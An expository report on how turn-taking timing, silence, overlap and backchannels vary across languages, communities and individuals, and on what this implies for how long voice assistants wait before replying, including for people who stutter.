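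Sidnell did not record Reisman's villagers, so he couldn't show that Reisman had misheard them. But listeners can easily overestimate how much people talk over each other. In 38 hours of telephone calls in English, Levinson and Torreira found that about 30% of speaker changes involved overlap, but both people were speaking at once only 3.8% of the time. Of the 200 overlaps they examined closely, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief agreement such as "yeah". A listener who counted each of these as a competing turn could also have described the callers as talking simultaneously.

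In a similar case from Australia, an ethnographer had observed that Aboriginal speakers may join a conversation without attending to what others are saying. But Gardner and Mushin examined overlap in recordings of two Aboriginal women and found that their turn-taking was overwhelmingly orderly (*Post-start-up overlap and disattentiveness in talk in a Garrwa community*, 2007).

Jaakko Lehtonen and Kari Sajavaara wrote about the "silent Finn" and suggested that Americans might need "tolerance of silence" to cope with the long gaps in Nordic conversation. *The Origin of Protoconversation* points out that this reputation does not rest on systematic measurement. The ten-language study did not include Finnish, but it found the slowest replies in Danish, which fits the stereotype. Swedish does not fit it, since the median gaps in Heldner and Edlund's recordings of Swedish, Dutch and English were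 all between 110 and 130 milliseconds.

The stereotype also confuses how much people talk with how long they wait before replying. Someone who seldom speaks can still answer a question at once, so a reputation for being quiet is weak evidence of long delays before replying. Only those delays are relevant to an assistant's response time.

### Long silences in Garrwa conversation

The best case for a large cultural difference comes from Garrwa, an Aboriginal language spoken near the Gulf of Carpentaria in northern Australia. Mushin and Gardner recorded conversations among elderly women there who spoke a mixture of Garrwa, a local creole and Aboriginal English. In *Silence is talk* (2009), they found that about half of the silences lasted longer than 0.9 seconds. Gardner then timed 62 pairs of questions and answers and found an average gap of 0.75 seconds, 60% longer than the Danish mean.

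In one exchange, a woman the researchers call Daphne urges her two companions to hurry up so they can go and eat. One agrees after 1.2 seconds and the other after a further 2.4, but neither moves to leave. In another exchange, nobody responds to a question for seven seconds. The questioner tries twice more, then lets it drop without any sign of annoyance.

Yet the women follow the rules that Sacks and colleagues described. When a speaker selects somebody to speak next, usually by asking her a question, the reply tends to come within about a second and a half. When the speaker hasn't selected anyone, the silence can last several seconds, even in the middle of a topic. The women also sometimes answer with no gap at all, and when two of them start at once, one drops out. Gardner and Mushin therefore think the women use the same system but allow longer silences. In earlier work on American, British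 and Dutch conversation, people rarely let a silence exceed about one second unless they were busy with something else.

Gardner and Mushin are not convinced that culture explains the difference. The women had grown up together and were spending hours on a porch or veranda with few appointments and little to do. People in that situation may talk or stay quiet, and nobody treats silence as a failure to keep the conversation going. Anglo-Australian couples who recorded themselves at home in the evening sometimes talked just as slowly. One wife waited 4.3 seconds after asking a question, and a couple discussing who would have the car left silences of up to four seconds.

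The couples show that Anglo-Australians can talk at this pace, but not how often they do. Gardner and Mushin report no average for them to compare with the Garrwa figures, and the Garrwa corpus has only five main participants, all elderly women. Culture could also affect timing indirectly. If people in one community spend much more time sitting together without a task, they will have more slow conversations, even if they would talk as fast as anyone else at a dinner party. An assistant designed for the porch would still have to allow for the silences, whatever caused them.

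The 0.75-second figure is also not strictly comparable with the ten-language results, because Gardner and Mushin measured up to the first sound of the reply. They note that the women often nodded or gestured before speaking. Stivers and colleagues would have counted such a nod as the start of the response, so their method would probably have given the Garrwa speakers a shorter average.

### What other recordings add

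Studying only yes/no questions may also have made the ten languages look more alike than they are. The longest Garrwa silences came where nobody was obliged to speak, and Stivers and colleagues did not measure silences of that kind in their ten languages. They did check the restriction in Dutch, and Kendrick (2015) reports in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* that the timing of answers there did not differ significantly from a random sample of all speaker changes. That result is weak evidence about Garrwa conversation, however. Unpublished data from the same project also show that questions beginning with words like "who" or "why" take longer to answer than yes/no questions.

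Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld have since compared recorded conversations in 24 languages. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, gives their average gap between turns as 59 milliseconds, even shorter than in the ten-language study. This is further evidence that quick changes of speaker are common around the world. But the average alone doesn't show that the languages are alike. If overlaps count as negative gaps, as they usually do in such work, a half-second overlap and a half-second silence average to zero.

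The average gap between turns can vary almost as much between studies of one language as between the languages in Stivers and colleagues' ten-language study. For English, Levinson and Torreira list means of 410, 460 and 480 milliseconds from other research, compared with 236 in the ten-language study. For Dutch, they list one study with a mean gap of 108 milliseconds and another with a mean overlap of 78 milliseconds. The studies differed in their methods and in the conversations they analysed.

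When people do the same task, the differences between languages can nearly disappear. In a set of telephone calls about planning a trip, the average gap was 363 milliseconds in German, 380 in English and 389 in Japanese. Japanese speakers were the fastest in the ten-language study but slightly slower than the other two groups here. These averages are geometric means, which cannot include overlaps, so the difference between the two studies doesn't mean that Japanese speakers slow down by nearly 400 milliseconds on the telephone. The calls cover only one task and three languages, but they allow a fairer comparison than chat among friends in one country and formal discussion in another.

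The medium also affects timing. Xia, in *Temporal Aspects of Turn-Taking in Zoom Conversations*, had the same 20 German speakers do the same kind of task in person and over Zoom, working in pairs to find differences between two pictures. The median gap between turns was 270 milliseconds in person and 437 on Zoom. Transmission delay accounts for part of the increase, but subtracting the 30 to 70 milliseconds that researchers assume for it still leaves the Zoom gaps roughly 100 to 140 milliseconds longer.

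Timing also differs within a language community. An analysis on Language Log used a collection of American telephone calls with about 2,000 times as many measurements as the English part of the ten-language study. The median was 30 milliseconds when two women talked and 130 milliseconds when two men did. That 100-millisecond difference is a third of the range of medians across the ten languages. Individuals and particular pairs of speakers also have their own habits, which *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (2025) investigates.

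Anyone who compares languages using large corpora labelled by different teams could easily mistake labelling errors for cultural differences. *From Independence to Interaction* (2025) compares two corpora, one with a median gap of 120 milliseconds and the other with a median overlap of 404 milliseconds. The paper attributes the implausibly long overlaps to imprecise labelling of where speech starts and stops. An error of that size is larger than the timing difference between Danish and Japanese.

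Television is even less reliable as evidence of conversational timing. *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing* (Arnold, Ballier and Saloev, 2026) measured gaps in more than 4,500 episodes of 30 American sitcoms and found medians from 275 milliseconds in *Brooklyn Nine-Nine* to 929 in *The Big Bang Theory*. Much of the variation probably comes from editors and studio audiences. Gaps within half a second of a camera cut had a median of 711 milliseconds, compared with 424 for the rest.

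Arnold and colleagues also measured 51 podcasts made with Google's NotebookLM, which generates a discussion between two synthetic hosts. The median gaps between turns were around 300 milliseconds, with almost no overlap. They describe this as close to the shortest gap speakers can manage, which seems wrong, since people in most of Stivers and colleagues' languages were faster. The podcasts do stand out for having less varied timing and less overlap than real American conversation, so they would be a misleading model of it.

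It is hard to tell from these studies how much of any measured difference is due to the language itself. The ten-language study compared similar talk in each place and coded it all the same way, so its ranking is more trustworthy than one pieced together from separate corpora. But it covers only one kind of question in one set of recordings per language, so its figure of 309 milliseconds for Italian may not hold for other Italian conversations.

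### How large is a few hundred milliseconds?

Levinson and Torreira cite a finding by Heldner that people do not perceive a gap or an overlap shorter than 120 milliseconds. By that standard, the 41 milliseconds between the Dutch and Tzeltal means are probably inaudible, while the 460 between Japanese and Danish are nearly four times the threshold. (Strictly, this is the threshold for noticing a gap at all. Telling a gap of 300 milliseconds from one of 400 is a different task.)

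On average, a Danish reply arrives more than two syllables later than a Japanese one, based on the 206 milliseconds per syllable that Xia's speakers took when they talked face to face. *Do language and culture impact the way we take turns talking?*, ALTA Language Services' account of the ten-language study, understates the difference as about the length of one syllable.

Languages also differ in which replies count as "on time". ALTA reports that these came after about 200 milliseconds in Danish and Lao, compared with 83 in Tzeltal and 36 in Japanese. A delay that sounds ordinary to a Dane may therefore sound late to a Japanese listener. The delay also counts toward the silence that, in experiments, starts to suggest reluctance at around 600 milliseconds.

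Response times vary so much within one conversation that a single reply reveals little about the speaker's culture. In Xia's face-to-face recordings, the standard deviation of the gaps was 270 milliseconds, as large as the median. Over an evening, however, a visitor might well notice that replies tend to come a little later than she expects. Stivers and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity explains the ethnographers' reports, because observers noticed a real difference in tempo and mistook it for a different kind of conversation. That is plausible, although it explains reports of long silences better than Reisman's report of villagers all talking at once.

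An assistant that always replied after 700 milliseconds, the short end of the usual range for silence timers, would be slower than the average speaker in all ten languages. It would reply about 230 milliseconds later than the average Danish speaker and nearly 700 milliseconds later than the average Japanese speaker.

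## What do silence, overlap and listener sounds mean to different speakers?

A silence before an answer can sound like thought, reluctance or a bad connection. People interpret it based on the question, who is answering and what they are used to, as well as its length. English, Italian and Japanese listeners all think a slow "yes" sounds less willing than a quick one. But friends can enjoy silences that strangers find awkward, some people welcome overlap that others resent, and the usual place for an "mhm" differs between languages. Nearly all the evidence comes from people talking to other people, so its implications for assistants are mostly inferred.

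### What a late reply predicts

Accepting a favour request or an invitation is usually easier than refusing it. Conversation analysts call the easier response *preferred* and the harder one *dispreferred*. The terms describe social norms, not private wishes. A guest may long to refuse an invitation, but people will expect an excuse if she does. Sometimes the dispreferred answer is "yes". In 2013, a Toronto councillor asked the mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the past two years. Ford was silent for eight seconds, then said, "Yes I have."

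Conversation analysts had long held that dispreferred responses come late, but their evidence was mostly single cases and averages, and a few very slow refusals can raise an average. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, therefore timed 195 individual replies to requests, offers, invitations and suggestions in recorded English telephone calls. Most refusals came just as quickly as most acceptances. For both, the first word most often came about a quarter of a second after the other person had finished. (Measured to the first audible sound, refusals tended to come slightly earlier, because people often breathe in before refusing.)

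The difference showed up among the slow replies. A quarter of the refusals took longer than about 700 milliseconds, compared with 9% of the acceptances. Kendrick and Torreira's percentages work out at 18 refusals and 11 acceptances among these late replies, so their claim that such replies are refusals "with very few exceptions" is overstated. Nine of the 11 acceptances were hedged or grudging, along the lines of "yes, as far as I know", which leaves only two plain yeses among the 29 late replies. A long gap is therefore good evidence that the answer won't be a simple "yes", but weak evidence that it will be a "no".

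The first sound of a reply can be more informative than the silence before it. Replies that began with "well" were refusals 78% of the time, compared with 67% for "um" and 21% for replies with neither of these words nor an audible breath. Designers sometimes have assistants say "um" or "well" to cover a delay. If users hear these words as they would from a person, the filler might suggest a refusal more strongly than silence would.

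People also act on a silence before the other person answers. In one call that conversation analysts often cite, somebody asks whether a place has a good cook. After 1.7 seconds without an answer, the same speaker asks, "Nothing special?", and the other person says, "No." The speaker had taken the silence as a bad sign and rephrased the question in the negative so that the other person could agree. Marta might do the same with a slow assistant, asking "Is this dough ready?" and then, a second and a half later, "Not yet?" If the assistant then said "yes" to the first question, she would hear it as the answer to the second and leave the dough when she should have baked it.

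Refusals can also come quickly. Kendrick and Torreira found 18 with no softening, and a third of these began before the other person had finished speaking. One woman was offered some frozen fruit in return for a favour and turned it down with "for goodness sake". Hesitating would have suggested that she had done the favour for a reward, so refusing quickly was the generous answer.

### How listeners judge a slow "yes"

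These recordings show which answers tend to follow a long gap, but not how people interpret the gap when the answer is the same. Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) tested this in *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, using staged telephone calls in English. One speaker asks for something, such as a lift, and the other says "Sure!" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Listeners rated the second speaker's willingness on a six-point scale, and gave lower ratings after longer silences.

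Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) extended the experiment to Italian and Japanese in *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence across speakers of American English*. They modelled the calls on a real conversation between friends and tested native speakers in their own countries. Besides requests, they included assessments, in which one speaker gives an opinion and the other agrees. Longer silences lowered the ratings in all three language groups. The groups' average ratings also differed, which the researchers attribute to different expectations about agreement.

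A difference in average ratings doesn't show that silence affected ratings more in one language than in another. The silences also may not have seemed equally long. In their notes, Roberts, Margutti and Takano report that the American speaker took 4.8 seconds over a passage that took the Italian speaker 6.22 and the Japanese speaker 7.35. They warn that speech rates are hard to compare across languages, but a 600-millisecond gap might well stand out more in a faster conversation.

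Broad labels for cultures are a poor guide to these judgments. *Silence in Interaction* (Garcia Hernandez, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, repeated the request experiment with native speakers of Dutch and of Papiamento, a creole language of the Dutch Caribbean. Theories of "high-context" cultures, in which people leave more unsaid, suggested that the Papiamento speakers would mind silence less. The thesis used scores for Venezuela and Colombia as a guide because there was so little research on the islands. Longer silences lowered the ratings, particularly among the Papiamento speakers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. A student project can't rule out a difference, but the results don't support the prediction.

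Listeners make allowances when they can see another reason for a delay. Polish listeners heard people agree to small favours, such as making coffee, after a gap of either 200 or 1,200 milliseconds. The longer gap made native speakers of Polish sound less willing, but it made no difference for speakers with a Chinese accent, presumably because listeners thought those speakers needed time to find the words. Listeners made no such allowance for trivia questions, where a slow answer made both groups sound less knowledgeable and less confident.

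Something similar may happen with assistants. Marta knows that her assistant depends on a server, so when it says "sure" after a second's delay, she may blame the Wi-Fi rather than think it is reluctant. If it takes as long to tell her how much yeast to use, she might still trust the answer less. Both are guesses, since the listeners were judging human voices. But users are less likely to attribute a delay to the server when the assistant sounds more human.

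### Fast replies and long silences

Response speed also affects how close people feel. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation* (2022), Templeton, Chang and colleagues had 66 people hold 322 ten-minute conversations, mostly with strangers. Afterwards they watched recordings of themselves and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment. They felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps, and at moments within a conversation when the gaps were shorter. The other person's speed mattered more than their own.

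To test whether fast replies themselves make a conversation seem better, the researchers also edited six short clips, changing only the gaps, and played them to 450 people online. Cutting each gap to a fifth of its length made the speakers seem more connected and the conversation more enjoyable. Doubling the gaps made the conversation seem less enjoyable, but listeners did not rate the speakers as significantly less connected than in the original.

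A quick reply may work as a sign of attention because it takes some attention to produce. *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers* reports that people whom observers judged to be listening well tended to reply a little faster. Templeton and colleagues call speed an "honest signal" because differences of under a quarter of a second are too small for people to control consciously. This reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant, because its developers can choose how fast it replies, and it can answer promptly without having followed what the user said. If users respond to its speed as they would to a person's, a fast assistant will seem more attentive than it is.

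Shorter gaps between turns are not always better. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*, examined gaps of more than two seconds in conversations between 261 pairs of strangers and 65 pairs of friends. Friends had more of these gaps and felt more connected as they entered one, while strangers felt less connected. Three raters who watched 100 clips without knowing which pairs were friends found the strangers' gaps more awkward, increasingly so as the gaps got longer.

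The rise among friends only just reached statistical significance, and the conversations took place at one American college. Any stretch without words counted as a "gap", so a gap could contain laughter or a gesture. Friends laughed in their gaps more often than strangers did, and strangers were more likely to change the subject afterwards. Friends who stop talking for three seconds may therefore still be communicating, whereas a voice assistant that pauses for that long usually gives the user nothing to see or hear.

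Silence can convey care in other settings too. Templeton and colleagues cite therapists who say they use it to show empathy and give clients time to reflect, and a study of doctors and patients in which silence helped patients feel understood. They also cite a robot experiment in which people felt awkward just watching a human and a robot leave long gaps.

An 800-millisecond wait could therefore be heard in different ways. If Marta has asked the assistant to text her sister, the wait may sound grudging. If she has just admitted to shouting at her son, the same wait may sound caring, and an instant answer glib. If she has only asked for the time, she will probably think something is wrong with the connection. A timer can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they differ in what she said.

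### Silence among the Western Apache

The strangers at the American college found silence awkward, while friends were at ease with it. Expectations were nearly the reverse among the Western Apache of Cibecue, a settlement of 800 people in Arizona. *To Give up on Words* (Basso, 1970) draws on sixteen months of fieldwork there between 1964 and 1969 and describes six situations in which people thought it right to keep silent, including meeting a stranger.

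People in Cibecue considered it presumptuous to introduce strangers to each other, and they suspected that a stranger who started chatting at once wanted something or was drunk. In one case, two men who had never met joined the same four-man cattle round-up, and nobody introduced them. They camped together but did not speak to each other until the fourth night, when one of them remarked of the other, "I've been watching him and I know he is all right." After that they talked a lot.

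Silence was also proper between young couples who had just begun courting, and between parents and children who had come home from boarding school. Parents might stand with a returning child for 15 minutes before anyone spoke, and the child usually spoke first. They worried that school had taught their children to look down on them, so they listened for a few days to find out. The other three situations involved someone enraged, someone recently bereaved, and a patient in a curing ceremony. Basso had attended more than 75 such ceremonies and had only six times seen people break the rule against talking to the patient.

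Basso argued that people kept silent when they didn't know where they stood with somebody. A stranger might become a friend or an enemy, a child might have changed, and a person in a rage or in mourning might act unpredictably. People could wait to speak until the relationship was clearer. A preliminary report by Priscilla Mowrer, herself a Navajo, described similar silences among Navajos near Tuba City. Basso considered her report suggestive but did not claim that his explanation held everywhere, or even for every Apache silence. He had noticed other kinds of silence, such as silence out of respect for people in authority, but his data on them were incomplete.

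Basso's findings don show how long an assistant should wait before answering a question, because he was describing people who did not start talking, sometimes for days, and he did not time their replies. His findings matter more for how chatty an assistant should be with somebody it has only just met, or with somebody who is upset. People in Cibecue would have found a cheerful run of questions on the first day pushy. Basso's informants also believed that trying to calm an enraged person made things worse, so their advice would rule out the usual soothing apology when a user shouts. But if the assistant followed that advice and said nothing, the user might think it had broken.

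The fieldwork is more than fifty years old and covers a single settlement. It relies on observation and interviews, with few counts of how often people followed the rules. Basso wrote the paper partly to correct the stereotype of the silent Indian, whose silence popular writers had attributed to causes such as "lack of personal warmth". He instead described particular situations in which people in Cibecue thought silence was right, and explained why. A developer who used his paper to give every Native American user a slower assistant would repeat that stereotype.

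### Overlap as interest or as interruption

Overlap can show enthusiasm. In one telephone call that Kendrick and Torreira discuss, a woman invites a friend to come and see her sometimes, and the friend says "I would like to" before the invitation is over. Waiting for the end might have sounded less keen. About 15% of the plain acceptances in their sample began in overlap, compared with 2% of ordinary refusals.

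How much overlap people like depends on their conversational style. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner in California in 1978 and analysed it in *Conversational Style* (1984). Three of the six people at the table, including Tannen, were New Yorkers of Jewish background, and the others were two Californians and an Englishwoman. The New Yorkers often talked along with one another to show interest, and the speaker carried on. Tannen calls this style "high-involvement". The other three had a "high-considerateness" style, in which a good listener leaves the speaker room. They tended to stop when a New Yorker joined in, and afterwards felt that the New Yorkers had dominated the conversation.

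In that book and later work, Tannen argues that "interruption" is a judgment about somebody's conduct. Anyone can hear on a recording that two people are speaking at once, but calling it an interruption blames one of them for speaking when they had no right to. Yet an interruption takes two people, because one has to start and the other has to stop. If the Californians had kept talking, the New Yorkers' remarks would have remained friendly accompaniment. Defining interruption as an attempt to take the floor doesn't remove the difficulty, because the listener still has to guess the speaker's purpose.

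An assistant that stops talking whenever the user makes a sound behaves like the Californians. If it is explaining why dough needs to rest and Marta's mother says over it, "Oh, I always give it an hour," she may only have meant to join in. By stopping, the assistant turns her remark into an interruption, and she has to ask it to go on. But if it kept talking, a user with the other style who wanted a turn to speak would feel ignored.

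One dinner among friends is a small sample, and Tannen was both a guest and the analyst. It still shows that a national label can cover people with different norms, since five of the six guests were American and they disagreed about what counted as rude. Garcia Hernandez cites related work by Tannen on New York communities of East European Jewish descent, whose members deliberately avoid silence in conversation. An "American English" setting would have to suit both these New Yorkers and the Californians.

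### "Mhm" in English, Japanese and Mandarin

How often and where listeners use backchannels, the kind of overlap usually considered harmless, varies by language. *The conversational use of reactive tokens in English, Japanese, and Mandarin* (Clancy, Thompson and colleagues, 1996) compared recorded conversations in the three languages. Its category of "reactive tokens" includes remarks such as "really?" as well as sounds such as "mhm".

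Mandarin listeners used these responses much less often than English or Japanese listeners. Mandarin and English listeners tended to wait until the speaker's sentence was grammatically complete, while Japanese listeners often responded mid-clause. In Japanese, such responses are called *aizuchi*, and a speaker who gets none may wonder whether the other person is still listening.

If an assistant's developers assumed that a backchannel comes at the end of a clause and that anything earlier is a barge-in, the assistant would keep stopping for Japanese users who were only showing that they were following. It could also misinterpret the word *hai*, which means "yes" but as a backchannel often means no more than "I'm with you". An assistant that hears *hai* halfway through describing a train ticket should not take it as permission to buy the ticket.

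Speakers may also interpret the assistant's own "mhm" differently. Marta might find it reassuring while she dictates a long recipe, because it shows that the microphone is working. A Mandarin speaker who hears it in the middle of every clause might think the assistant is hurrying her along. The reassurance can also be misleading. When a person says "mhm", it suggests that they have at least roughly understood what the speaker has said so far, but a system can produce the sound based on timing alone. A user who has heard it throughout a recipe will be more annoyed to find that the assistant missed an ingredient.

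The comparison is thirty years old, and it cannot represent everyone who speaks the three languages. Mandarin alone has hundreds of millions of speakers across several countries. Counting utterances also leaves out nods, so a listener who says little may still be responding throughout. A voice-only assistant can't see those nods, and if it checks whether such a user is still there, it will interrupt someone who was listening.

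## Should an assistant adapt its timing to a culture or to the individual?

The evidence favours adapting to the individual. People who share a language differ so much in their timing that a group average predicts little about any one of them. But adaptation takes time and can go wrong, so an assistant needs a sensible starting point and a way for users to override its timing. Developers can combine four policies: one default for everyone, a default for each language or region, adaptation during the conversation, and a setting that the user controls.

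### One default for everyone

A single default wait time cuts some people off more often than others. Lea and colleagues at Apple measured the difference using recordings of 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter. The threshold in Apple's standard end-of-turn detector cut off about 3% of requests from the general public, but 23.8% of requests from these speakers. For seven of them, it cut off more than half. The problem was worst for people with frequent blocks, in which speech stops although the speaker is trying to continue.

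The team then raised the detector's threshold for deciding that a request was over. They chose three new thresholds using recordings of 50 other people with mild, moderate or severe stutters, and tested these thresholds on the original 41 people. The delay here is the time from the end of a request until the detector stopped listening.

| Threshold tuned for | Requests cut off | Median delay | Slowest 5% took at least |
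|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The "moderate" threshold would serve most of these speakers well. But applying it to everyone would add roughly 1.7 seconds to the wait for a typical reply, and only about 1% of people stutter. A developer who designs for the average user will therefore keep the short wait.

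Newer voice models still interrupt people who pause for a long time. *People Making Conversation* (2026) found that GPT-Realtime started talking in 5% of pauses shorter than 0.8 seconds, but in 69% of those longer than 2.5 seconds. Its reply arrives about a second after the user falls silent, so it mostly interrupts longer pauses. Raising the model's silence limit from 300 to 500 milliseconds reduced the number of pauses it spoke in from 78 to 50 out of 296, but this won't do much for somebody who regularly pauses for three seconds.

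Other people may also need a longer wait. Lea and colleagues expect it to help people with expressive aphasia, who take longer to find a word, and people with Parkinson's disease whose speech stops unpredictably, though they tested neither group. Young children often take 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond, according to research cited in *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking*, by Cavalcanti and Skantze. People using a second language may need extra time to form a command.

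Dementia lengthens people's pauses, but age alone is a poor guide to who needs more time. In the telephone calls that Cavalcanti and Skantze analysed, older speakers left slightly shorter gaps before replying. However, few of the speakers were very old, and someone who replies quickly can still pause often while speaking.

### What has changed since 2023

People who stutter still report being cut off. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech therapists for *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*. About 42% of those who stutter did not use voice AI. Those who did often called mainstream systems such as Siri "not very accessible" or worse, and a recurring complaint was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. One person wrote, "I would change the fact that they stop listening when you start stuttering."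 The respondents came through therapists' networks and local communities, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how many people who stutter avoid these products.

The survey came out before GPT-Live. OpenAI says ChatGPT Voice now waits when a user pauses to think. This may well help people who stutter, but the launch announcement reports no tests with them, and a block in the middle of a word sounds different from a fluent speaker's pause for thought.

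*Cripping AI* (2026), which draws on work with the stuttering nonprofit AImpower.org, argues for treating stuttering as part of the normal diversity of speech instead of relying only on medical categories. This is a useful corrective to the table above, whose thresholds depend on clinical grades of severity, because people shouldn't need a diagnosis for an assistant to wait longer for them.

### A default for each language or region

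The conversation analysts Brandt and Hazel (2024), in *Towards interculturally adaptive conversational AI*, argue for adapting to culture. People learn from their communities how to do things such as open a telephone call or make a request, and communities differ. Designers base their products on their own habits or on recordings of the people they have studied, so a product suits some users better than others, and users have to adjust to it if it can't adapt. Brandt and Hazel cite a review which found that about 90% of design research on conversational interfaces from 2017 to 2022 used participants from Europe and North America.

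They therefore propose an assistant that could detect a language, a regional variety, or a habit such as how someone answers the phone, and adapt its behaviour accordingly. They concede that this "may seem like a moonshot", but think language models trained on transcripts from many communities could make it possible. The argument is persuasive about who has to adapt when norms clash, but it supports regional timing defaults less well because most of its examples concern wording, formality and tone of voice.

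Cavalcanti and Skantze studied timing more directly, using the Fisher corpus of 10,950 telephone calls in US English, in which 11,684 people talked to strangers for up to ten minutes on a set topic. For each speaker in each call, they averaged the time between the end of the other person's turn and the start of the speaker's own, counting overlaps as negative. This gave 21,900 averages, with a mean of 0.30 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.23.

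Many people took part in several calls with different partners, up to a maximum of four. A statistical model could therefore separate the habits that speakers took with them from call to call from whatever the two people on a call had in common. The differences between the averages broke down as follows:

| Factor | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Pair | 41.5% |
| Individual speaker | 12.8% |
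| Topic | 0.9% |
| Sex | 0.9% |
| Age | 0.8% |

A speaker's age and sex barely help predict how soon they will reply. Knowing who the speaker is helps more, but two strangers on the same call were closer to each other in their timing than either was to their own timing on another call. Cavalcanti and Skantze call this "dyadosyncrasy", from "dyad", a pair.

The figure for pairs may include effects specific to one call, such as a delay on the line or a topic that bored both people, because no two people talked to each other twice. The study also measured gaps between speakers, whereas an assistant cuts people off during pauses within a turn.

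Since everyone spoke US English, the results can't show how much a person's language matters, but they do show that timing varies widely within one language. One standard deviation either side of the mean runs from about 0.07 to 0.53 seconds, roughly as wide as the range of averages across Stivers and colleagues' ten languages. The comparison is only rough because the two studies measured different things. A default based on language could still be a reasonable first guess, but an assistant should give it up quickly.

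It also isn't obvious which group a user belongs to. For *Stylizing the Ideal User*, Leblebici interviewed and observed ten Turkish speakers who had moved to Germany. One had set Siri to German and got it to call a Turkish contact by pronouncing the name as a German would. An assistant that relied on his accent or language setting would have classified him as German. Leblebici found that the assistants could not process sentences that switched languages, and that their designers seemed to picture each user as a monolingual speaker of the national language. A timing default tied to the language setting would rest on the same assumption, but someone who speaks Turkish to her mother and German to her colleagues may have a different rhythm with each.

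Guessing from an accent also risks stereotyping. An assistant that waited longer whenever it heard an Indian accent would be slow with people who have spoken English all their lives, and some of them would find it condescending. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) report that assistants do time their speech less well with Indian-English speakers. The study scored eleven systems on how closely their timing matched people's. The best system averaged 0.47 out of 1, and scored 0.07 lower with Indian-English speakers than with North Americans. Human partners scored about equally high with every group, so the conversations weren't inherently harder to time. Better prediction for Indian-English speakers therefore seems more promising than a fixed longer wait.

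People do not always want a machine to talk as a person would. *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces* (Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Japanese users preferred an assistant to use plain language for travel plans, although people might well use polite forms in a similar situation. Japanese users might also want an assistant's response times to differ from a person's. Asking them has pitfalls, though. When Seaborn and colleagues gave German and Japanese users a translated questionnaire about voice assistants, the items on how flexibly an assistant communicates were not related to one another in the same way in the two countries.

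A bad regional default could also go unnoticed for a long time. Brandt and Hazel cite a study in which native speakers blamed the device when something went wrong, while second-language speakers blamed their own language skills. People who blame themselves are unlikely to complain, and a developer could easily mistake the lack of complaints for satisfaction.

### Adapting to the speaker

An assistant that learns from the individual speaker doesn't have to guess which cultural group she belongs to. People adapt their timing to each other in this way, but current voice models apparently don't. Shamsaie and Modarressi gave each system a profile of the speaker, based on about 15 minutes of her other conversations, describing habits such as her usual pauses and her tolerance of silence. They then swapped the profiles of speakers with opposite habits. On a scale from 0 (identical timing) to 1 (no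 overlap), human timing shifted by 0.23, while no system's shifted by more than 0.024. Most of the systems received the profile as a written summary, which they may never have learned to use, so the result doesn't rule out adaptation by other means.

The simplest way is to set the wait from the speaker's own recent pauses. Suppose that Marta's assistant uses a silence timer and starts every new user on a wait of one second. It keeps a record of her last 30 mid-turn pauses and finds the length that only the longest tenth of them reach (the longest of ten pauses, say, or the third-longest of 30). If *P* is this length and *n* is the number of pauses so far, the assistant could use this rule:

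wait = (10 × 1.0 + *n* × *P*) / (10 + *n*)

The one-second default has the same weight as ten real pauses, so one or two early pauses can't change the wait much. With fewer than ten pauses, *P* is the longest so far. The pauses in the table are invented. On an ordinary day, *P* is 0.6 seconds after two pauses and 1.4 seconds after ten or more. When Marta is hurrying to catch a bus, *P* is 0.4 seconds after two pauses and 0.5 seconds after ten or more.

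| Pauses so far | Wait on an ordinary day | Wait when she is hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 s | 1.00 s |
| 2 | 0.93 s | 0.90 s |
| 10 | 1.20 s | 0.75 s |
| 30 | 1.30 s | 0.63 s |

For the first minute or two, the assistant has almost no evidence of how Marta pauses. After two pauses on the ordinary day, its wait has even moved slightly in the wrong direction. If she pauses four times per minute of speech, the assistant needs two and a half minutes of her speech to hear ten pauses and seven and a half to hear 30. It can hear that many soon enough in a long conversation, but it could take days if she only sets timers and adds flour to lists.

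Suppose the assistant learned a 0.63-second wait from her on the morning of the bus, and she talks to it again that evening at her usual pace. Say that 35% of her ordinary pauses last longer than 0.63 seconds and 20% last longer than one second. The assistant will at first cut into 35% of her pauses, instead of the 20% it would have interrupted at the one-second default. It needs about 15 evening pauses to get back to a one-second wait, because by then about three of the last 30 will have been longer than a second. Over those 15 pauses it will cut her off four or five times, compared with three at the fixed default. One remedy is to let the wait rise above the default but never fall below it, though the assistant would then be a little slow for people who always talk fast.

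An assistant that adapts to the individual can't measure a pause it has interrupted. If it replies after one second and records the silence as a pause, its records will contain no pause longer than a second. It will then shorten its wait, which will cause more interruptions and make the recorded pauses shorter still. To avoid this, the assistant has to recognise when it has cut someone off and count the silence as a long pause. This is fairly easy if the person says "no, wait, eggs too", but if they give up, it looks exactly as though they had finished. People who have learned to rush so that machines don't cut them off will also leave short pauses, which would seem to confirm that the short wait suits them.

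A person's recent pauses are a particularly uncertain guide to how long an assistant should wait if that person stutters. Most of Toyin and colleagues' respondents said they stuttered much more in formal or high-pressure situations and with certain people, and many noticed differences between their languages. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 34 of 61 respondents said their speech changed during the day. A wait learned while someone was alone at home might be much too short when their boss is listening. On a shared device, the assistant also has to know who is talking, because it can't use one person's pauses to set the wait for another.

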